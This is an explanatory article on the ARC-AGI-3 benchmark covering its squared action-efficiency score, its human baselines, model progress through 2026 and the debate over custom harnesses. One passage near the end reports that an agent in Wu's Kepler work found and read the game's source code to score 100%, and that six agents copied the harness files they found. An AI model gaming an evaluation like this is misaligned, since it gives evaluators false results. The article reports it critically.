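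The Foundation also mapped the games as graphs. Its software started from the opening position of a level, tried each available action, recorded the resulting position, and continued from there, merging identical positions. The graph gives the exact probability that random play wins a small level, and limits on that probability for a larger one. The Foundation could then check levels against its rule that random play may win at most once in 10,000 tries.

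Yet in the paper's own example, random play beats level 1 of ls20 once in 355 tries, far more often than that threshold allows. First levels are presumably exempt, since the paper says elsewhere that an occasional lucky win on a tutorial is acceptable. Level 1 contributes at most 3.6% of the score for a seven-level game.

These checks deal with random play, but a program can also search systematically. Rudakov and colleagues wrote one that remembers every position it has seen and heads for the nearest action it hasn't tried. It learns nothing about the rules, yet in eight-hour runs it beat a median of 30 of the 52 preview levels, although ls20 had too many positions for it to get through from level 3 onwards. Counting moves is the main defence against this kind of player.

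### Are the public games easier or harder?

ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public tasks for every private one. The Foundation deliberately reversed that balance for ARC-AGI-3, which has 25 public games and 110 hidden ones (55 semi-private and 55 private). The hidden games use a wider range of mechanics that overlap little with those of the public games, so developers can't learn much about them from the public set.

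The ARC Prize Foundation has contradicted itself about which set of games is harder. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that both people and AI will do worse on the hidden games than on the public ones, but the Foundation's later testing policy predicts that AI systems will score higher on the semi-private set than on the public one.

For the few models with published scores on both sets, the results mostly support the paper. *Schema* collects the Foundation's results for three versions of GPT-5.6. The strongest, Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. Terra scored 2.3% and 0.8%. Luna's scores of 0.0% and 0.2% are too close to zero to mean much.

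A model might also do better on public games because it saw them in training. That is unlikely to explain much, because the training data of all three models ended in February 2026, a month before the release. But some of the public games had been online since the 2025 preview.

Three models from one company are limited evidence, and all of them failed most of the games. The policy dates from after the release of the much stronger GPT-6 Astra, so the Foundation may have had newer results in mind, but it doesn't cite any. Outsiders can't check, because the Foundation publishes game-by-game results only for the public set, according to a Stanford page on *ARC-AGI-3*. For now the paper's account has better support. It would also be odd to expect a community entry to do worse on the public games, since its developer could practise on them.

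### From moves to a score

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE (pronounced "ray"). It compares the number of actions a player takes on each level with a human baseline. Only actions in the game count, so a model can think for any length of time between moves, or use any tools it has, without losing points.

The number of actions made a large difference in the preview competition, which used an early form of the score. Rudakov's program beat 12 levels but took 278,158 actions, and scored 3.64%. An entry called Fluxonian, which used a language model, beat only five levels but took 11,890 actions, and scored 8.04%.

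Let $h_l$ be the human baseline for level $l$, and $a_l$ the number of actions the AI took to beat it. The score for that level is

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right)$$

and a level that the AI doesn't beat scores zero. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit, and one that takes three times as many gets a ninth.

The score for a game is a weighted average of its level scores, in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2 and so on. In a game with $L$ levels, the weights add up to $L(L+1)/2$. If the AI beats the first $k$ levels, its score for the game is

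$$E = \frac{2}{L(L+1)}\,\min\left(\frac{k(k+1)}{2},\ S_1 + 2S_2 + \dots + kS_k\right)$$

The first term in the brackets is the total weight of the levels the AI has beaten. It caps the score, so fast play on early levels cannot make up for levels the AI never beat. The benchmark score is the plain average of the scores for all games.

Take a game with five levels (real ones have more). An AI matches the human baseline on level 1, takes twice as many actions on levels 2 and 3, and fails on level 4, so it never reaches level 5:

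| Level | Weight | AI's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Same as baseline | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | Twice the baseline | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | Twice the baseline | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | Not beaten | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | Not reached | 0 | 0 |

The weights add up to 15, so the game score is 2.25/15, or 15%, even though the AI beat 60% of the levels. Without the squaring, the score would be 23%.

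ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a real run scored this way, in which Claude Opus 4.7 beat level 1 of the game ka59 in 37 actions and got no further. The game has seven levels, so level 1 is worth 1/28 of the total score. Opus scored 2.04%, so the human baseline for that level must have been 28 actions. On ar25, which has eight levels, Opus also beat only the first and scored 0.15%, so it must have taken more than four times as many actions as the human baseline.

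To save money, the Foundation stops a model on any level once it has used five times the human number of actions. A level won at exactly that limit would earn 4%, so the cut-off barely lowers the score on that level. It lowers the total score more by keeping the model from trying the later levels, which carry more weight.

### The cap

The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3*, $\min(1.0,\ h/a)^2$, caps the ratio at 1 before squaring it. The Foundation raised the cap to 115% in April 2026. The scoring page in ARC Prize's documentation limits a level score to 1.15, so this cap applies after the squaring. Replacing 1.0 with 1.15 in the printed formula would allow a score of 1.15 squared, or 1.32. An AI reaches the cap by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, and using even fewer doesn't raise its score.

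Under the old cap, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one could still score less than 100%, because the fast levels could not make up for the slow one. Now they can, to a small extent. In the five-level example, an AI that earned 1.15 on each of the first four levels could take 19% more actions than the baseline on the last and still score 100% for the game.

So a score of 100% doesn't strictly mean that an AI was at least as efficient as the baseline on every level, although ARC Prize describes it that way. A score below 100% also doesn't mean that the AI used more actions than people overall. With the software described in *Schema*, Claude Fable 5 finished the game g50t in 486 actions, while the baselines for the game's levels add up to 879. It scored 96.4%, so it must have used more actions than the baseline on at least one level.

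The Foundation scores each level separately so that long levels don't dominate the score. In the game vc33, level 6 takes about 50 actions and level 1 takes fewer than five. If the levels were scored together, wasting five actions on level 6 would matter as much as doubling the number of actions on level 1.

### Which human?

When the games launched, the baseline for each level was the second-lowest number of actions among first-time players who completed it. This excluded the best result, which might have been a fluke, but still compared AI with one of the most efficient players on each level.

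In April 2026 the Foundation replaced it with the median, partly to reduce the effect of luck. On at least one level, an early choice that the player had no way of judging could make the lowest possible count impossible to achieve. Against a very tight baseline, one such unlucky guess could largely determine the score.

The new baseline is the median among people who beat the level, not everyone who tried the game. When an even number of people beat it, the Foundation uses the slower of the middle two, which it calls the "upper median". If four people beat a level, the third-fastest sets the baseline.

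If only two or three people beat a level, the median under this rule is still the second-fastest, so the change made no difference on the levels that stopped nearly everyone. Only two of the 12 people who played sp80 got through all six levels, and the slower of them sets the baseline for level 6, which counts for 29% of the game. Far more people beat level 1, so its baseline is closer to ordinary play, but it counts for only 5%. "Median human" is therefore a loose description of the standard, because fewer and more skilled players set the baselines for the levels that count most.

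ARC Prize says the two April changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point. These changes are probably also why sources report two sets of launch scores. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the original scores as 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.26% for GPT-5.4, 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.00% for Grok 4.20. *Schema*'s list, which draws on the Foundation's reports and leaderboard as of September, gives 0.4% for Gemini, 0.2% for GPT-5.4 and 0.1% for Grok.

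The new rules can't explain all of this. The median is never lower than the second-best count, so rescoring the same run could raise GPT-5.4's result but not lower it. The lower figure must come from another run, or perhaps from a different reasoning setting. Both figures are so small that the difference hardly matters.

### Objections to the score

The forum user momom2 objects that the score penalizes anything below human level "quadratically for no reason" and gives the hardest levels the most weight. In momom2's view, this makes the score informative only for systems already close to human performance.

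Without squaring, an AI that took twice as many actions as a person would get half the credit, which the Foundation considers too much for such inefficient play. The Foundation also wants blind search to score poorly. It gives later levels more weight because players can sometimes beat the early ones by chance, and because only the later ones require everything the player has learned from the game.

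Weighting later levels more heavily is easier to defend than the squaring, because those levels better test whether a player has learned the game. In Chollet's own formula for intelligence, doubling the experience a system needs would at most halve the result, but the squaring here takes away three quarters of the credit for the same doubling. Counting actions is also easier to justify than the squaring because, as ARC Prize argues, a tally of finished games would not measure how much experience a player needed to finish them.

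For strong systems, the squaring probably matters less than the weights. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports a run in which an AI agent beat 143 of the 183 public levels, or 78%, and scored 59.4%. On 66% of the levels it beat, the agent was at least as efficient as the human baseline, so the squaring didn't lower its score there. Most of the missing points probably came from the 40 levels it didn't beat, which are always the last levels of a game and count the most.

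Another objection is that 100% sounds like ordinary human performance, although OpenAI estimates the average tester's score at 48%. The rules make such a gap likely because testers who got stuck earned nothing for the remaining levels, and the baselines for those levels come only from people who got further. An AI that scores 50% may therefore already play about as well as the average person who came to the test centre. The Foundation's documentation accurately says that the baseline reflects "typical proficient human performance", which is a higher standard than average performance.

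## How models went from under 1% to human-level play in 2026

On May 1, 2026, five weeks after ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best official score was 0.43%. By early September it was 62.7%. The Foundation records each move in official games and whatever the model writes about it, so its staff could see how the play changed as the scores rose.

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 25 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (best of four at launch) | 0.37% |
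| May 1 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| May 1 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| June 1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

All of these scores are from the semi-private games, using the minimal harness that the Foundation now calls Standard. Gemini's score predates the April change to the human baseline. According to OpenAI, this harness discards the model's private reasoning after every move, and the model starts its next turn with a record of earlier moves and any notes from its replies.

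Scores rose more sharply than play improved, because a model that gets stuck early in each game earns very little. xAI did not keep up with the other companies. ARC Prize lists its Grok 4.5 at 0.32% in July and Grok 4.6 at 2.11% in August.

### Failures in the spring

For its May study of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, ARC Prize analyzed 160 recordings of public games. Staff first wrote a correct strategy for each game. They then had two AI coding tools, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, compare the models' reasoning with that strategy step by step to find where the reasoning went wrong. They looked for patterns across games, then across the two models, and then checked the findings by hand.

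The most common failure, according to the Foundation, was to identify correctly what an action did but not what it was for. In cd82, the player must use a container of paint to reproduce a target shown in the top left corner. Opus had identified the key that rotated the container by step 4 and the one that applied paint by step 6. It never combined these into a plan to turn the container the right way and then dip it, and it scored 0%.

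The models also mistook the games for other games, even though the designers had left out familiar pictures so that outside knowledge wouldn't help. Their reasoning mentioned Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and many more. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, the symbol-matching game, as a version of Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at bricks, and it also scored 0%. A known game can suggest useful things to try, as Sokoban suggests pushing things, but the models carried over whole games, including goals and controls that ls20 doesn't have, and wasted actions testing them.

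The third failure was to beat a level without learning the game. Opus beat level 1 of ka59 in 37 actions using a false theory, that a click teleports the active character, because the level was easy enough for this to work. Level 2 required matching shapes and pushing them, but Opus kept a version of its theory, "click each target to fill it", and never recovered. In ar25, it got the first rule right, that two objects move as mirror images. In level 2, the mirror line itself can move, which Opus discovered at step 227, but it then began inventing rules about punching holes.

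The two models also failed in different ways. Opus tended to settle quickly on a theory and act on it, even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas and was more likely to mention the right one, but it rarely committed. On ar25, it named the mirror effect but then moved on to comparisons with Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi. The Foundation calls these failures "wrong compression" for Opus and "failure to compress" for GPT-5.5, where compression means reducing many observations to a short rule.

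That contrast is less certain than the individual examples. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the default tests, so the Foundation ran it again in an "analysis mode" meant to produce fuller descriptions of the ideas it was considering. That mode may also have led the model to generate more ideas, which could explain some of its indecision.

### From 1.5% to 62.7%

Opus 4.8 worked out the games' rules faster than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes it as reading the games "as objects & systems, not pictures". By the fifth frame of the game ar25, it had written that blue had moved three cells left and orange three right, and that the two were reflections about column 31. It beat the level in 24 actions, compared with 136 for Opus 4.7. In dc22, a maze game, it worked out by frame 30 that toggles connect the maze, and it cleared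 three levels. Opus 4.7 had spent 295 actions and 17 resets on that game without identifying which object it controlled.

On level 4 of dc22, Opus 4.8 then spent about 490 actions on five theories that contradicted one another, with long runs of identical clicks. The Foundation presents this as a new kind of failure, in which early success leads the model to pursue a wrong goal on the next level. The failure looks a lot like Opus 4.7's on ka59, but it came later in the game.

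GPT-5.6 Sol was the first model to beat an entire game in the official tests. According to the Foundation's analysis, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge, Sol almost always worked out the core mechanics. In the game lp85, where tiles move along horizontal tracks and a vertical loop, it wrote that it should "park" the lower tile one step to the right so that the loop could move the upper tile without disturbing the lower one. The note ended with "ACTION6 48 37", a click at column 48, row 37.

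When Sol lost, it went wrong later in the process than the spring models had. It could find the rules of a game, but it couldn't combine what it had learned into a working plan when a level needed a long chain of inferences.

Two weeks later, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. ARC Prize reports that it beat five public games that no model had beaten before, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* adds that it played four of them at or above human level. The Foundation only had time to test it on the games at the High reasoning setting, so it may be capable of a higher score.

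What the Foundation hadn't seen from a model before was algebra. Opus 5 translated scenes into notation and wrote equations for reflections. MindStudio's *How Claude Opus 5 Cracked ARC-AGI-3 With Algebraic Reasoning*, a software vendor's blog post, paraphrases one of them. Write $x_4$ and $x_5$ for the centres of two objects and $a$ for the position of the mirror line. Then

$$x_4 = 2a - x_5$$

If the line is at column 31 and object 5 is at column 28, object 4 must be at column 34. Opus 4.8 had described the same relation in words, for a line at column 31. The equation still holds when the line moves, as it does in level 2 of ar25. A few hundred actions later, in a different puzzle, Opus 5 reportedly extended the idea to two dimensions.

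Some people doubted how general this improvement was. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives Opus 5 a knowledge cutoff of May 2026, after the public games had appeared. The Decoder reports a much smaller gain over Opus 4.8 on Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzles made by Guanghan Ning. On one Witness game that combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8. Kamradt replied that this could be an isolated case, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC-AGI-3's steep scoring probably explains some of the difference between its twentyfold rise and the modest rise on Witness, but I would not expect it to explain all of the difference.

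GPT-6 Astra doubled the record again in September. ARC Prize had seen other models write themselves shorthand notes, but Astra's were unusually precise and dense. In s5i5, the player clicks on controls that rotate coloured mechanisms and change their lengths. One of Astra's notes for this game reads:

```
9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)
```

This is a list of controls. The 9 and the 14 are colours, and the pairs in brackets are the cells to click. So a click at (39,4) apparently shortens the colour-9 mechanism, a click at (49,18) rotates something, and a click at (59,11) lengthens the colour-14 mechanism. Another note is a plan:

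```
extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1
```

Astra is to extend the colour-8 mechanism to length 3, shorten the colour-10 mechanism to length 2, and then shorten colour 8 to length 1. The first step is presumably temporary, like Sol's parked tile, because colour 8 is later shortened again. Sol had needed a sentence of English to describe a similar manoeuvre. Short, exact notes help in a harness where notes are the only part of a model's thinking that survives to the next turn.

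Astra's score varied with the reasoning setting, from 17.5% at low to 62.7% at max. Oddly, it scored 35.2% with reasoning set to "none", twice its low-effort score and higher than Opus 5's record. Perhaps a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in the reply, which the harness keeps.

### Changes to the harness

The Standard harness changed slightly between March and September. ARC Prize announced a new system prompt, the instructions a model receives before it plays, alongside the Opus 4.8 result. Staff had noticed that GPT and Gemini models, unlike the others, often replied with only an action. The new prompt makes explicit that text in a reply carries forward to later turns, which the original only implied.

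If a model's private reasoning disappears after each move and its reply is just "ACTION1", none of its conclusions carry over to the next turn. The spring scores of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro may therefore understate how well those models could play, and some of the jump from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol may come from the prompt. The effect could be large, but its size is unknown because the Foundation decided not to retest the six earlier models, which would have cost an estimated $40,000.

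But it can't explain most of the rise in scores. Claude models were already writing out their reasoning in their replies, and they went from 0.18% to 30.2% between May and July. Sol and Astra both came after the change.

Spending rose as well. The semi-private run of Opus 4.8 cost a little over $10,000, and the Foundation then announced a cost limit for each game. Sol's run at its highest setting cost nearly $20,000, and Astra's cost about $26,000. But higher spending didn't necessarily mean a higher score. Astra's run at max was the cheapest of its six runs with this harness, and its run with reasoning set to "none" was the most expensive, at almost $50,000.

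### Fewer moves than people

Before the launch, the Foundation expected people to remain more efficient than AI systems in the number of actions they used. It thought that even an AI that could beat a game would probably need far more moves than a person to learn how the game worked. But ARC Prize found that Astra, at the max setting, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

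These figures come from the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's private reasoning between turns. They are impressive because the human baselines leave out everyone who got stuck.

But the comparison favours models in one respect, because it counts the moves a player makes to test a plan but not the time spent thinking it through. Astra could reason for as long as it liked before each move. The human testers had a time limit and earned money for finishing games, and pressing a key takes a fraction of a second, so it often made sense for them to try something and see what happened. They would probably have used fewer actions if they had been trying to minimise them.

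Astra's semi-private run with these settings cost about $17,300 for 55 games, or $315 a game, while each human tester cost about $13 to $18 a game.

The Foundation now describes the efficiency of leading models as close to binary. Once a model has grasped a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do, but until then it may make no progress. This makes sense if a model can use the rules it has written down to plan a route before moving. In ar25, Opus 4.8 had the reflection rule after five frames and finished the level 19 actions later. On level 4 of dc22, it still had no consistent rule after 490 actions. Brute-force programs don't follow this pattern, since they can beat levels slowly without learning the rules.

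Two things complicate this finding. The cut-off at five times the human number of actions rules out very slow wins, so the results look more binary than they otherwise might, though it still allows wins at two, three or four times the baseline. Efficient play also doesn't prove that a model understands the game. Opus 4.7 beat level 1 of ka59 with only nine more actions than the human baseline, though its theory of what a click did was wrong. Efficient play over several levels in a row is much better evidence, because a wrong theory tends to fail on later levels.

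### What written reasoning can show

Most of this account relies on what models wrote while playing, but a model's explanation of a move may not match the computation that produced it. The model might write down a sensible rule but choose its action for another reason, or use a rule it never writes down.

The notes in the Standard harness deserve more trust than an explanation given afterwards, because the model sees them again on later turns and can act on them. If Astra writes down the wrong coordinates for a control, it may well click in the wrong place ten moves later. But the model also sees earlier moves, so it could work out a rule again without using its note. A direct test would be to change a note mid-game and watch what the model does next.

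With the Provider Adapter harness, the Foundation can't see the private reasoning that Astra keeps between turns, so the run that beat people on action counts is also one of the hardest to explain. According to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, the harness also trims long outputs and reasoning before sending them to the Foundation's server, to keep each record within 16 kilobytes. The full responses remain in the tester's local recordings.

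The people and programs reading the traces can also disagree. In May, the Foundation wrote that Opus 4.7 had correctly described the mirrored movement in ar25 by step 4. In June, it wrote that Opus 4.7 had needed 136 actions of probing to beat that level and had never stated the rule. The two posts may describe different runs, since 160 recordings of two models on 25 games must include some repeats. But the Foundation used them as opposite examples of whether the model discovers rules quickly, so a single recording is weak evidence of what a model can generally do.

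A trace is better evidence of where play broke down than of why. The Foundation saw Sol find the rules but fail to build a plan from them, and concluded that Sol's reasoning failed as the chain of inferences grew. OpenAI looked at some of Sol's games and saw the same struggle, but blamed the harness for discarding Sol's plans after every move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old history instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

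## Harnesses built for the games and the case for excluding them

OpenAI nearly tripled Sol's score on the public games by changing how the model kept its memory. Other developers changed much more. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes software in which a model writes Python programs that simulate each game and saves what it learns. With this software, Sol scored 85.1% at less than $20 a game. By September, several systems had scored 100% on the public games.

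None of these scores counts on the official leaderboard. In March the Foundation decided that official tests would use no harness, and it set up the community leaderboard for everybody else's results. Critics think testing without a harness makes models look much weaker than they are.

### What a harness can include

People use the word "harness" for at least five things, and the Foundation's minimal setup already included some of them:

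| Part | In the official setup of March 2026 | In other developers' harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Each frame as text | Pictures, sometimes with the animation between moves |
| Prompt | Five sentences, the same for every model | From 11 lines to about 600 |
| Memory | The model's earlier replies | A complete log of the game, or files of notes |
| Tools | None | Python, file search, image tools |
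| Strategy | None | For example: simulate the game, test the simulation, then plan with it |

Even the interface can matter a great deal. *Kepler* (Wu, 2026) describes an agent that spent days on the last level of the game sp80. The agent received only the settled board after each move, and it reported searching about 410 million possible solutions without finding one that worked. After Wu added pictures of the animation between moves, the agent noticed a deflection rule it had missed. Wu cautions that the earlier records also contained clues to the rule, so the pictures may not have been essential.

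A developer can put strategy into the program as well as the prompt. According to ARC Prize, the second-placed entry in a mid-2026 contest on hidden games had a rule that made exploratory clicks favour small, rare-coloured shapes that looked like buttons. The rule relied on something its developer had already worked out about how these games tend to look.

The March rules in *ARC-AGI-3* are meant to exclude two kinds of overfitting. In task-specific overfitting, someone who has seen particular games prepares a system that then plays them. Domain-specific overfitting means preparing a system for this type of game in general, for instance by training it on similar games or writing strategies into its harness. The Foundation counts even choosing tools as preparation if a developer chooses them with the benchmark in mind.

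In practice, official runs gave models no tools, not even a plain Python interpreter. A company could still run its own tools behind its API, because the Foundation cannot see what happens there.

### The Foundation's argument

The Foundation wants to test models, not their engineers, an aim that follows from Chollet's idea of developer-aware generalization. This argument for excluding harnesses is hard to dispute when the harness is a prompt that explains the games, but less convincing when it is a Python interpreter, which contains no knowledge of them.

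The Foundation also wants models to play under the same conditions as its human testers, who got no coaching and no tools. In September it ran GPT-6 Astra in a harness that let the model execute code. ARC Prize describes the result as the combined performance of a model and its tools, because the testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. In tu93, a maze with guards, Astra wrote separate programs for finding routes, handling combat and predicting patrols, which no tester could have done in 20 minutes.

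Taking the tools away doesn't make the conditions equal, though. People see the game as a picture and remember what they did a minute ago, while a model depends on its harness for both.

The Foundation also argues that good general ideas will in time be built into the models and raise official scores. Its example is chain of thought. By its account, outside researchers first used a harness to get GPT-3 to reason step by step, and OpenAI then developed the idea internally and eventually released it to customers as the model o1.

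If that is right, excluding harnesses does no lasting harm, but official scores can miss a real advance in a harness for a year or two. The forum user momom2 compared excluding them to forbidding chain of thought on ARC-AGI-1, and expected the games to become trivial once a company trained a model to build its own harness as the first step of any task.

Experiments can test the Foundation's remaining claim, which is that harnesses built for some games don't work on games their designers haven't seen, let alone in other domains.

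### Do harnesses carry over to new games?

The March paper's evidence comes mainly from a harness that Duke University researchers built with the Foundation's sponsorship. It lets a model search the record of its earlier moves by running Python code. The researchers had three games to work with (ls20, ft09 and vc33), and the harness solved all three in about as many actions as people needed.

The Foundation then tested the harness on the full public set, which the researchers had not had access to. On a variant of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On bp35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The Foundation took this as clear evidence that success on familiar games does not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

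But neither tr87 nor bp35 was among the three games the researchers had. The 97.1% was a success on an unfamiliar game, so the two results show that transfer was uneven, not absent. And bp35 is a harsh example, since it was also the hardest public game for people.

*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the Duke team's own account of a later version of its harness. The harness logs every move and board, and the model searches the log with ordinary programming tools. Opus 4.6 averaged 42.4% over the 25 public games with this harness. A harness that scored 100% on three games and zero on the rest would average only 12%.

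Fox and colleagues' explanation for the unevenness is that the log helps most when the current board doesn't show everything a player needs to know. In m0r0, where the player steers two blocks through a maze, GPT-5.5 scored 100% in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2% without it. In sb26 and cd82, the board shows most of what matters, and the model did well with or without the log.

By July anyone could study all 25 games, so the 42.4% is not a clean test of transfer. A launch-day result is a better one. Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a score of 36.08% with Opus 4.6, for $1,005. In its harness, Arcgentica, a lead agent takes no actions in the game itself and delegates to four others, which explore, theorize, test and solve. They return short summaries, so the lead agent's context doesn't fill up with grids.

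Symbolica had tried its approach on the same three early games as the Duke team. Its published scores average 34% on those games and 36% on the other 22. These averages don't suggest that the harness worked only on games its developers knew, though an average of three games is noisy and the Foundation may have altered those games before the release. The harness scored 69.2% on tr87 and 0.2% on bp35, much the same pattern as the Duke harness, so bp35 was probably too hard for Opus 4.6. Later models beat the game in similar harnesses, though in the Duke team's tests, running that one game with Claude Fable 5 cost $298.

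Chollet had a different complaint about Arcgentica. In *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, a Hacker News discussion, the user lairv passed on Symbolica's statement that the harness wasn't specific to ARC-AGI. Chollet replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and told people to read the prompts. He could be right even if the harness transfers to games its author has never seen, because a prompt may help on every game in the benchmark and be useless for anything else.

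Even short prompts can contain some knowledge of the benchmark. In a prompt of about 30 lines, the Duke team tells the model that most games have a step budget or timer, that a rise in the score means a cleared level, and that connected shapes may be walls, goals or the player. The Foundation's prompt contains none of this information.

There is also a little evidence on whether the harnesses help in other domains. Fox and colleagues tried their log on NetHack, an old dungeon game that can last over 10,000 moves and ends for good when the player dies. The model played the same dungeon five times in a row. Its best result averaged 24.5% with a log of all its earlier attempts and 13.5% without one, on a scale that estimates the chance of going on to win. The team wrote a new prompt for NetHack but kept the method of saving everything and searching it with code.

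*Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) went in the other direction, moving a harness from Pokémon games to ARC-AGI-3. The harness rewrites its own instructions, memory and skills as it plays. It scored 20.5% on the public games, when the best official score for any model was 1.5%. All of these tests used games, so they don't show that a harness transfers to accounting or chemistry, but the March paper's blanket claim was too strong.

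### Near-perfect scores on the public games

Most of the high scores on the public games come from systems that write a simulator. Schema, whose failure on ls20 illustrated what happens without error checking, is the best-known example. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, compare the method to the way a physicist works:

1. The model decides which groups of cells are objects and which of their properties matter.
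2. It writes a program that takes a board and an action and predicts the next board.
3. The software runs this program on every move so far and reports where the predictions were wrong, so that the model can correct the rules.
4. When the program fits the record, the software searches it for a sequence of moves that wins.
5. The model plays that sequence in the real game, and stops to revise the program if the board doesn't change as predicted.

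Planning in a simulator suits the scoring rule well, because a model can try a million plans without using a move in the actual game. But if the simulator is missing a rule, the search can go on forever, as in the game sp80.

The table shows results for the 25 public games. The results for OpenClaw, OPINE-World, NOOA and Retrodict come from ARC Prize's community leaderboard, and the others come from Symbolica, Wu, and Fox and colleagues. Nearly all the results are self-reported.

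| System | How it works | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | A general agent harness with memory and code, adapted by the Foundation | 5.2% | $2,912 |
| Arcgentica | A lead agent directs four specialized ones | 36.1% | $1,005 |
| OPINE-World | One agent plays while another rewrites a simulator and tries to break it | 78.4% | $1,040 |
| NOOA (NVIDIA) | An agent builds reusable simulation code and keeps a memory | 85.1% | $332 |
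| PRO-LONG with Fable 5 | The model searches a complete log with code | 94.6% | $1,500 |
| arc-code | Standard Claude Code with an 11-line prompt | 96.2% | About $540 |
| Schema | The model writes and tests a simulator, then plans in it | 99.0% | At least $6,447 |
| Retrodict | Each rule must explain the recorded history before the agent spends moves on it | 99.9% | $654 |
| Kepler | A simulator, with a final replay of the best solution | 100% | $778 |
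| AVO (NVIDIA) | A supervisor redirects a general coding agent | 100% | Not published |

The systems in the table use different models, so their scores don't show which harness is better. OpenClaw's run dates from May, while the systems near the top use models from the summer. It is more informative to compare harnesses running the same model. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 40.7% on the public games under the official minimal setup. In that paper's own harness, which has the model write and run code, Opus 5 scored 99.9%.

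It's less clear which part of a harness produces such gains. Fox and colleagues tested variations of their system with GPT-5.5. When the model could only read the log, it scored 23.1%. Text search raised this to 27.2%, and Python raised it to 38.3%. Letting the model write and edit files added only three more points. Deleting its notes after every turn hardly changed the score, because the model could look everything up in the log again.

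Python and a complete record therefore seem to matter more than elaborate instructions. GPT-5.5 wrote a simulator for m0r0 without a prompt requiring one. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compared four versions of an agent and found that, at the strongest reasoning settings, the agent didn't need a harness to impose simulators and checks. AVO is designed to work without simulators, and so is VISTA, a system from MIT that also scored 100%. VISTA looks at pictures of the game and reasons in ordinary language.

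Results with the 11-line prompt suggest the same thing, at least for strong models. With the prompt, Opus 5 came within four points of the perfect score it got in Kepler. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.7% with the prompt and 96.0% in Kepler, so the extra software may matter more for weaker models. These results fit the Foundation's prediction that good strategies move into the models, although the tools have stayed outside them.

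### What a public score can hide

The Foundation released a program that contains no AI and scores 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human moves. It shows only that a perfect score on known games requires no intelligence when the moves are already stored. Momom2 mistook it for proof that a harness had already solved the benchmark.

Nobody accuses the leading systems of anything this crude, but their scores have subtler problems. Wu documents several in Kepler's development. In one run, an agent looked around the computer, found the source code of the game it was playing, and read all 2,172 lines. It then scored 100% without having modelled the game. Wu had already presented this run as evidence that the harness worked, but a clean rerun scored 46.9%.

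Wu then tried to measure what the harness contributed by giving the same model only basic tools. All six agents found the harness's files on the computer and either copied them or wrote programs to use them. Wu withdrew the conclusions and says the harness's contribution is still unmeasured.

Many scores also leave out practice, whereas human testers got one try and every exploratory move counted. Kepler's agent first learns a game and writes down a winning sequence for each level, which a program then plays with no model involved. The official score for its 100% run counts only the program's play. Wu's records contain at least 13,688 actions for the whole campaign, against about 7,300 in the scored levels. The Algebraic World Model system had unscored sessions before its scored ones in 22 of the 25 games.

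Choosing the best of several runs raises scores further. GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2% per run in the Duke harness, but taking its best result on each game from five runs gives 60.1%. Schema replayed any game that scored below 80, using a stronger model or setting, and kept the better result. The gain is smaller when scores are already near the top of the scale. When Wu applied a similar rule to an early version of Kepler, the score rose from 97.8% to 98.3% with Opus 5, and from 94.0% to 95.5% with Sol.

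Some public results have fewer of these faults. The Duke team's 94.6% for Fable 5 is an average for single runs, with a fresh workspace for each game and a limit of 2,000 actions. But Fable 5 came out after the games did, so its training data may have included them. All these developers could also test their software repeatedly on the same 25 games, and Wu made 330 runs in total. Even a developer who writes no game-specific rules will tend to keep changes that happen to help on those games.

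### The competition on hidden games

Entrants in the ARC-AGI-3 track of ARC Prize 2026 could not do this with the games that decided the result. Their software had to play 55 private games offline, using an open model. Tufa Labs, a research company in Zurich, won with a score of 72.56%, according to ARC Prize's December results. Fields Model, the winner on ARC-AGI-2, came second. Nobody won the track's $700,000 grand prize.

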